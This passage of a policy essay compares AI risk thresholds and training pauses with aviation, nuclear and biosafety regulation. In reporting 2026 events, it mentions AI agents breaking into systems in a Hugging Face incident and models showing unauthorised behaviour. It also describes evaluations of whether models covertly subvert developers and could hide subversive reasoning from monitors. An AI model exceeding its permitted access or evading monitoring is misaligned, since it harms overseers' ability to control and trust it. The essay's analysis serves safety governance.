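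Adding up every possible hazard on an aircraft to check it against this total turned out to be impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft in service and each flies 3,000 hours a year. The fleet flies 3 million hours a year, so a failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an accident about once in 333 years. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, they would cause an accident about every three years.

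All three inputs were rough, and the figure of 100 was chosen mainly for convenience. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. European regulators plan to apply the same limit to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

Besides meeting the one-in-a-billion figure, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can destroy it, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA adds that meeting the figure is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

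Less serious failures may happen more often. A "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, may happen at most once every 10 million hours, and a "major" one, which might injure some, at most once every 100,000. A manufacturer that underestimates how bad a failure would be therefore gets a much looser limit. Boeing rated unintended activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it, so the limit was 10,000 times looser than the one for a catastrophe.

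### Why AI companies measure ability instead

The British officials could begin with an accident rate because airliners had already flown millions of hours. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The chance of such a catastrophe also depends on things a developer can't test, such as how many people want to commit a terrible crime, how good their other tools are and how well their targets are defended. A developer can at least test whether its model finds security flaws or gives correct answers about growing a pathogen.

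Biologists have long worked in a similar way. A biosafety committee sets a containment level without calculating how often someone will become infected.

Anthropic copied this approach in September 2023, when it published a Responsible Scaling Policy with AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory containment levels. Level 1 was for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little more than a search engine or textbook. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Higher levels required better protection against misuse and theft of the model weights, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before it had the matching safeguards ready. In May 2025 it applied level 3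 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did.

The comparison with biology is imperfect because Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and could rewrite them. The CDC and the NIH publish the laboratory levels, so a university that finds level 3 too expensive cannot redefine it.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

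For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. Testers can check most of this, but they have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which count as well protected.

### What happened at the thresholds in 2026

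In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies set the pace. That argument is reasonable for a company on its own, but it means that the threshold does not stop development in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

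Anthropic can still choose to slow down. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident.

OpenAI's thresholds faced their main test that summer. Its 2025 framework committed the company to halt further development of any model rated Critical for cyber capability until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. By 18 August the company was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the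 model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, which *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

OpenAI went from its first public warning to release in less than four weeks, though it took several precautions during that time and just before it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident, then stopped training new models for two weeks, isolated its test environments better and added monitoring. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra's weights.

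OpenAI also restricted the strongest cyber tools to selected users. The broadly available version had safeguards that could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users might have to review an action the safeguards flagged, while for software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

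OpenAI spent money, accepted delays and annoyed some of its customers, which it might not have done without the threshold. In November it was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the value of a threshold that leads to stricter safeguards depends on judging correctly whether those safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI made that judgement itself while it was revising the rules. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each stage of development now needs a safety review, which the company's own advisory group may examine and a committee of its foundation's board oversees. An applicant for a reactor licence also reviews its own safety work, but the NRC then decides whether to grant the licence.

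### OpenAI's proposal for a common scale

On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. It wants a limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and it wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does.

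OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to place models on a common scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

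A single continuous number is attractive because a developer can track it during training, before anyone has tested the model for particular dangers. However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories will find it hard to compare scores, because the result depends on which text a company uses and how it divides the text into pieces. He also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step, which account for much recent progress. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

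Perplexity also measures general ability, and regulators do not know how general ability is connected to catastrophe. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how they behave or what their users can do with them.

### Putting a number on AI risk

A few people have proposed setting limits on AI risk directly. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told The Guardian in 2025 that companies building superintelligence should first calculate the probability of losing control of it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. His colleagues could use known physics to work out whether such a fire would sustain itself, an advantage AI developers lack.

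*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a more ordinary limit, which might state that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

The NRC's 0.1 percent rule can provide a starting figure. Applied to the risk of being killed in an accident, it would allow AI to add 5 in 10 million to each person's annual risk of death, or 4,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. An event that killed everyone would have to be less likely than 1 in 2 million a year, while an attack that killed a million people could have a chance of up to 1 in 250 a year. Most people would find 1 in 250 far too high, which is a good argument for giving large disasters extra weight. If the number of deaths is raised to the committee's 1980 exponent of 1.2, the limit for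 that attack would be about 1 in 4,000 a year.

Amodei estimated a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," which includes outcomes other than human extinction and is not an annual figure. Spread evenly over 25 years, that chance comes to about 1.1 percent a year. Even if only one in a hundred of those bad outcomes killed everyone, the annual risk of extinction would be more than 200 times the limit.

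Critics reply that such calculations are worthless because nobody can estimate the probabilities. They can cite the AEC, whose staff found its widely differing 1965 estimates useless. AI risks may be even harder to estimate, since reactors at least obey physical laws that engineers understand. An AI company required to submit a risk estimate could choose assumptions that put it below the limit, and a regulator with no better method could hardly prove it wrong. A precise-looking figure might then make a dangerous release seem safer than an admission of ignorance would.

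Aviation regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. The FAA does not apply its probability limits, such as one in a billion, to emergency lighting and certain equipment that helps people get out of an aircraft, because too many different events can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. An AI regulator could likewise set fixed requirements where it cannot calculate the risk.

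Anyone who sets a capability threshold must still decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework states how much harm counts as severe but gives no maximum probability for it. California's SB 53 has the same gap, since it defines a catastrophe partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident and requires only that the risk be "material". When OpenAI released Astra, it must have judged that the remaining chance of severe harm was small enough, but outsiders cannot tell whether that meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

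Some invented numbers show what such a judgement involves. Suppose that people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, that safeguards stop all but one in 1,000, and that one in 100 of the remaining attempts causes a catastrophe. That gives 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one per decade. If the safeguards stop all but one in 10,000, there is one per century. A company that declares its safeguards sufficient is making assumptions about figures like these, even if it hasn't written them down. Writing them down would at least let others see which assumption matters most and debate it.

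Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. A limit on risk would help set the capability thresholds, and developers would then rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding about particular models. The researchers also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The NRC arrived at much the same arrangement, with health goals at the top, a core damage benchmark below them and detailed engineering rules for each plant. It is probably the best model for AI at present. A legislature could set the acceptable risk to the nearest factor of ten, and the regulator would have to explain in public why it thinks its thresholds and required safeguards meet that limit.

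The limit should cover the whole industry, because the total risk grows with the number of companies. In the same way, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor means an accident about every 25 years across 400 reactors. If five AI companies each ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe a year, the world could expect one about every 200 years. With 50 such companies, it could expect one about every 20 years, even if each company stayed within its own limit.

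## Forbidding or pausing biological research in advance

A limit stated as a probability is of little use when nobody can estimate that probability. Biologists have faced this problem several times since 1974, and more than once they paused research until they knew more. The pauses covered some gene splicing, experiments that helped bird flu spread through the air, and plans for bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Each began before the research had caused a known disaster. In 2026 AI companies began to pause their own training, with much less agreement about what should happen next.

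### The moratorium of 1974

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put this DNA into the bacterium E. coli, which copied it each time it divided. But E. coli lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Nobody knew what would happen if a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped from the laboratory.

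The National Academy of Sciences gave the problem to a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one such experiment himself. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only that scientists think carefully before splicing other animal DNA. It admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

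The committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a body to oversee experiments on the dangers and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the closest precedent was in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany.

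Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No inspector checked, so this means only that no breach came to light. A breach would have been hard to hide, though, because few laboratories had mastered the technique and they followed one another's work closely.

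### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The participants replaced the pause on most experiments with graded precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench. Most work with animal viruses or the DNA of warm-blooded animals needed gloves, safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the corridor, so that air flowed in. At the top level, staff passed through air locks and showered on the way out.

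Researchers still had to postpone cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

Biologists at the meeting also realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they agreed to share these strains freely. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, then developed a strain of E. coli that depends on nutrients missing from the gut and dies on contact with bile.

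In June 1976 the NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into federal guidelines. These set a containment level for each permitted type of experiment and forbade six types, including the release of any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. They also forbade giving microbes a drug resistance they don't acquire naturally if that could make a disease harder to treat.

The rules loosened as knowledge grew, as Berg and his colleagues had expected. NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into E. coli and gave the bacteria to mice. The animals almost never became infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from January 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most work with the standard laboratory strains. It also replaced the bans with a requirement for special approval, which is why some drug-resistance experiments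 still need the agency's consent.

No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research, but this is weak evidence that the rules prevented one, since the hazard turned out to be far smaller than the committee had feared. The better argument for the pause is that it gave scientists time to find this out, though it delayed two kinds of experiment by seven months and led to some years of excessive precautions for others. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, thought even these restrictions too burdensome and was soon campaigning against the rules.

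### What Asilomar left out

Scientists regulated themselves only in the early months of the Asilomar process, although critics often fault it for self-regulation and a narrow agenda. Berg's committee asked for government guidelines from the start and got them from the NIH within two years. The NIH was hardly neutral, though, because it also funded much of the research and wanted it to succeed. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the same conflict of interest over reactors.

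The organisers of Asilomar kept the agenda narrow, limiting discussion to accidents and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. This helped the participants to agree in less than four days. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was then setting up a secret programme to engineer pathogens for war. Stopping that programme was a task for treaties and intelligence agencies. A pause that depended on scientists' goodwill could not have done it, and discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have helped either.

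Most participants were molecular biologists, who knew how to splice genes but not how bacteria survive in soil or sewage. Berg and colleagues acknowledged this gap and asked for joint research with specialists in infection and ecology. AI companies would need similar help if they paused to study biological misuse, because few machine-learning engineers have worked with viruses in a laboratory.

The guidelines also stayed narrow for fifty years, which shows how long regulators can take to extend a rule written for the newest method to older ones. They applied to a technique, so a laboratory that grew a dangerous natural bacterium without altering its genes fell outside them, although other rules might apply. The agency did not propose to change this until August 2026, with a draft policy that would cover unmodified human pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms (NIH, 2026).

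### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until animals in neighbouring cages began to catch it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin combined a bird flu gene with the 2009 pandemic virus. Both groups wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the new viruses would escape, or that someone would copy the method.

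Nobody has tested these viruses on people, and ferrets are only a rough guide to human infection. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) therefore goes too far in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* by describing the result as "a novel human pathogen", though the uncertainty is also a reason for caution.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. They extended it to a year and ended it in January 2013, saying that researchers could resume in countries that had decided on safety conditions. Laboratories with American funding had to wait a little longer for new federal rules. The pause gave governments time to write those rules, but the researchers who wanted to do the experiments decided when to begin it and when enough had changed to end it.

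The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, workers at the CDC may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency discovered that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. It also asked scientists to voluntarily pause existing projects.

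The ban on new funding, which lasted until December 2017, gives the best evidence for another standard criticism, that vague definitions stop harmless work. The pause first affected 21 NIH projects, and the agency later exempted ten, including five on MERS. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test vaccines had to adapt the virus to mice. This work fell under the definition because it made the virus more dangerous to a mammal, but it probably did not make the virus more dangerous to people.

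A system of exceptions can correct such mistakes, though scientists lose time waiting for one. In 2017 the health department tried to avoid the problem with a narrower policy, under which it reviewed projects likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The policy exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural viruses. Only a handful of projects went through the review over the following years, so critics who wanted stricter oversight complained that it covered too little research. A broader policy, published in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

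### From review to prohibition

President Trump signed an executive order the day before the 2024 policy was due to start. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. They took more than a year, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

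The ban covers experiments that meet two conditions. An experiment must seek, achieve or run a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new species or resist a useful drug. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example by overwhelming the health system with patients. Recreating an extinct pathogen is one of the seven outcomes, so Tumpey's 2005 work on the 1918 flu virus could not get federal money today if officials judged that it also met the second condition.

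The first condition alone would cover much routine microbiology, because laboratories constantly adapt organisms to new animals and study drug resistance. The policy therefore depends on how officials apply the second condition. It also depends on researchers drawing an even harder distinction, between a substantial risk of a forbidden outcome, which rules a project out, and a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, which may be acceptable. If experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, the project can still get funding after a new independent body reviews it. The policy attaches no number to either term.

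Microbiologists objected at once. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which called the categories broad and feared that the ban would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries. The experience of 2014 makes these worries credible.

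The new federal policy on gain-of-function research is deliberately broad. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that it can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of named pathogens. Lists are clearer, but the select agent list omitted SARS for years.

The penalties make vague wording riskier for scientists. A researcher must stop as soon as an experiment appears to have become forbidden, and report it within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise the problem, the institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. A cautious university may well drop any work that might be forbidden, including work that the reviewers would have approved.

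The suspension of May 2025 continued under the new policy. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders from 28 July, that suspended projects would stay paused until it had issued detailed requirements. The government's timetable allowed until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November for the guidance, and the suspension would lift only when both existed. Even if officials met every deadline, scientists would wait 18 months to learn whether they could continue.

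### Mirror life

The building blocks of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. It would work like an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms might not be able to digest, infect or detect it.

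On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not attack it. Many nutrients would have the wrong shape for it to use, but it could eat some, such as glycerol, that are identical to their mirror images. The scientists thought such an organism was at least ten years away. Several of them had been interested in making one, and the lead author, the biologist Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work towards it.

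The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in Science asked funders not to support creating them, but proposed no restriction on mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists discussed the warning at several international meetings in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the US barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms by listing it, in a footnote to its new policy, as a form of dangerous gain-of-function research.

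Mirror life is the clearest case of acting in advance, since mirror organisms do not yet exist. This also made agreement easy, because no laboratory had to stop an experiment that was about to succeed and no company had customers waiting. Scientists have already begun to argue about a nearer step, the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could produce mirror medicines cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. The American ban covers only organisms, so researchers can still try to build a mirror ribosome.

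### Research that the government does not pay for

Each of these American rules is mainly a condition of public funding. The 1976 guidelines bound institutions that took NIH grants, but companies without NIH grants could ignore them. In the late 1970s, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone and passed none.

The race to produce human insulin shows how such restrictions worked in practice. A Harvard team that wanted to clone the human gene needed the highest level of containment, so in 1978 it had to fly to a government laboratory at Porton Down in England, where it failed to clone the gene. Genentech, a new company with private investors, worked with academic partners to assemble the gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest containment, and produced human insulin first. Another group in the race, at the University of California, San Francisco,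 had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH certified it as safe.

Private companies were not legally required to follow the NIH rules, but their work caused no harm. Genentech's method was arguably safer than Harvard's, and the company said it followed the rules anyway. The San Francisco breach happened at a federally funded university. Competition seems to have affected compliance at least as much as the source of funding did.

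A government can make research guidelines binding on private laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments in 1976 while a panel of residents studied them. In February 1977 the city made the NIH guidelines compulsory for every laboratory within its limits, including private ones. Many biotechnology companies later moved there, so the binding rule evidently did not deter them.

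The 2026 policy only partly closes the gap. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report dangerous work even when someone else pays for it. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though not doing so could hurt its chances of future grants and contracts. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or country of concern takes part. Otherwise, the rules apply once someone proposes to make the organism.

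Limits enforced by withholding research grants would miss almost the whole field of frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so the threat of losing grants would matter very little to it.

### The AI training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice, for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in and again in September. KTVU reports that the company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

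Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by "at least six weeks". Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that pretraining will start in January 2027 instead of November 2026. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and make the model follow human intentions more reliably. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was too slow.

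| Pause | Who stopped | How long | Who decided when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Every laboratory known to do the work | 7 months | An international meeting |
| Airborne bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 leading researchers | 12 months | The same researchers, after some governments had set conditions |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Laboratories with federal money | 38 months | The government |
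| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | One company | 2 weeks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model, from November 2026 | One company | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic |

The AI companies had better evidence of danger than Berg's committee did. There were no known accidents with recombinant DNA in 1974, while OpenAI was responding to an attack that had happened. Anthropic said that no particular breach had prompted its delay, but it too had disclosed break-ins by its models. Both companies also needed time to strengthen their safeguards.

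Unlike the 1974 moratorium, these AI pauses were made by companies acting alone. The moratorium did little to set any laboratory back in the race for discoveries because its rivals had stopped too, and there was no biotechnology industry to lose money. An AI developer that pauses alone loses ground. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a competitor that keeps working for six weeks will increase that length by about 27 percent. That is a small gain, but Mint reports Amodei's point that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A longer pause would soon put a company at a serious disadvantage, which probably explains why these pauses were so short.

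Outsiders also had no say in when the work resumed. The biologists of 1974 left that decision to a meeting they did not control and published in advance what it should consider. Anthropic gave broad aims, security and alignment, but no test outsiders could use to judge whether it had met them. It could publish such a test without waiting for Congress or its competitors. It could also let outside examiners judge whether the model had passed, though it would remain free to ignore them.

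A law could supply the missing agreement by making every developer pause under the same conditions. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that this would work if regulators judged each model separately. According to Common Dreams (2026), they argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so approval could legitimize risky work. The alternative is to forbid a whole category of work, as the American government has done for mirror organisms and as some legislators now propose for superintelligence.

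A category of research is easiest to forbid when people can tell before they start that their work would fall into it. Nobody will build a mirror bacterium by accident, because it would take years of deliberate work on parts that have no other use in combination. The gain-of-function categories are harder to forbid, since an experiment can turn out more dangerous than its designer expected, so the policy requires scientists to stop when they notice this. AI is harder still, because a company trains a more capable model by much the same methods as the last one and may learn only after training that the model has crossed a forbidden line.

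## Proving safety before permission is given

An AI company may not know until after training whether its model has become dangerous, so a regulator would often have to decide on incomplete evidence. The regulator could then block a doubtful model only if the company had to prove it safe, rather than the regulator having to prove it dangerous. The United States requires no licence, so the burden of proof currently falls on whoever wants to stop a model.

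### Who has to prove what

The NRC's rule for hearings, *Burden of proof*, puts the burden on the applicant or on whoever proposes an order, unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. An operator therefore has to justify starting a reactor, but once it is licensed, NRC staff who want to order a change usually have to justify the order. This is a good reason to ask for proof before granting a licence.

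The NRC revised its hearing procedures in autumn 2026 to finish even the most complex cases within 18 months. The agency says it has not changed the standards applicants must meet (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). Although 18 months is quick for a reactor, it is slow for AI because models can advance so far in that time.

The applicant's main document is a final safety analysis report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* lists more than 40 things the report must contain, including the worst natural events on record near the site, the training of operators, a cybersecurity plan and the results of a probabilistic risk assessment. Even if the applicant argues that the core will never melt, it must assume that radioactive material has escaped from the core into the containment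 building and calculate the dose outside. The calculated dose to a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area must be no more than 25 rem in any two hours, which is 25,000 times the average dose around Three Mile Island.

An aircraft manufacturer submits drawings, calculations and test reports to show that its design meets the applicable rules, and certifies that it does. A biologist has less to prove, and mainly describes the organism, the genes to be inserted and the proposed containment. This works partly because the precautions are physical and standard, so an inspector can check the airflow in a biosafety level 3 laboratory without knowing much about the microbe.

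The United States might not be able to copy the reactor rule exactly when licensing AI. If a court treated permission to release a model as permission to speak, the government would have to justify each refusal. Congress could still require the company to supply the evidence and the regulator to show where that evidence falls short. A company that left out a required test would probably be refused a licence for that reason alone.

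### What a safety case contains

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British regulators have relied heavily on safety cases since the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators explain in writing why each platform was safe enough, because following detailed rules had not prevented the disaster.

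Work now under way at OpenAI can illustrate the parts. In November the company agreed to let Apollo Research assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will examine four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
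- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Together these could support a larger claim, for example that staff can use a model for research without a serious risk that it will sabotage their work. The company would argue that the model has not learned a tendency to sabotage, has shown none under pressure or in use, and could not hide one. The evidence would include training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour and trials of the monitoring system. The company would also have to state its assumptions, for instance that its logs are complete and that next month's tasks will resemble last month's.

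A good reviewer then looks for the claim on which the others depend, which here is that monitors would detect a model's reasoning about subversion. If a model could plan subversion unnoticed, OpenAI might see clean tests and records whether or not the model was safe. The reviewer should therefore spend most of the time testing this claim, perhaps by training a model to hide a plan and checking whether the monitors catch it.

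A safety case that nobody challenges can do harm. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and they treated the case as paperwork. An AI company that has released a dozen models without disaster could easily make the same mistake.

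### Multiplying small chances

Probabilistic risk assessment puts numbers on the argument. Engineers start with something that could go wrong, list the safeguards that should respond, and follow each chain of successes and failures to its end. Suppose a reactor has a fault that needs an emergency response once in 100 years. The shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000, the backup cooling fails 1 time in 100, and the core is damaged only if both fail. The expected frequency of core damage is

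1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per year

Multiplying like this is legitimate only if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that both draw power from one electrical panel, which is dead 1 time in 1,000. There is now a shorter route to the accident:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per year

The total risk is now about a hundred times higher than before. Almost all of it comes from the panel, and the original route adds very little, so making the cooling system ten times more reliable would hardly help. The sensible repair is to give one of the systems its own power supply.

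In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. It disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling because the cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. Operators used a pump designed for another job to keep the core covered with water.

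Nuclear engineers use defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that work in different ways, so that one cause is unlikely to defeat them all. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and a containment building encloses both. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments, but the containment building still worked because its walls do not depend on anyone reading an instrument correctly.

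OpenAI uses the same term for its own protections. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which it trains and tests models. It now also monitors most uses of its frontier models, and it thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access.

A regulator reviewing these layers should look for anything that could defeat several at once, such as a flaw in the infrastructure that hosts both the sandboxes and the logs. Using AI for defence could also make several layers fail together. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Models with similar training may share weaknesses, in which case multiplying their failure rates would make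 the combination look much safer than it is.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Probabilistic risk assessment entered nuclear regulation through the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the NRC published in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team that spent three years tracing possible accidents at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and that most melts would do little harm to the public. The summary compared this risk with more familiar ones and claimed that a fleet of 100 reactors was about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in a single accident.

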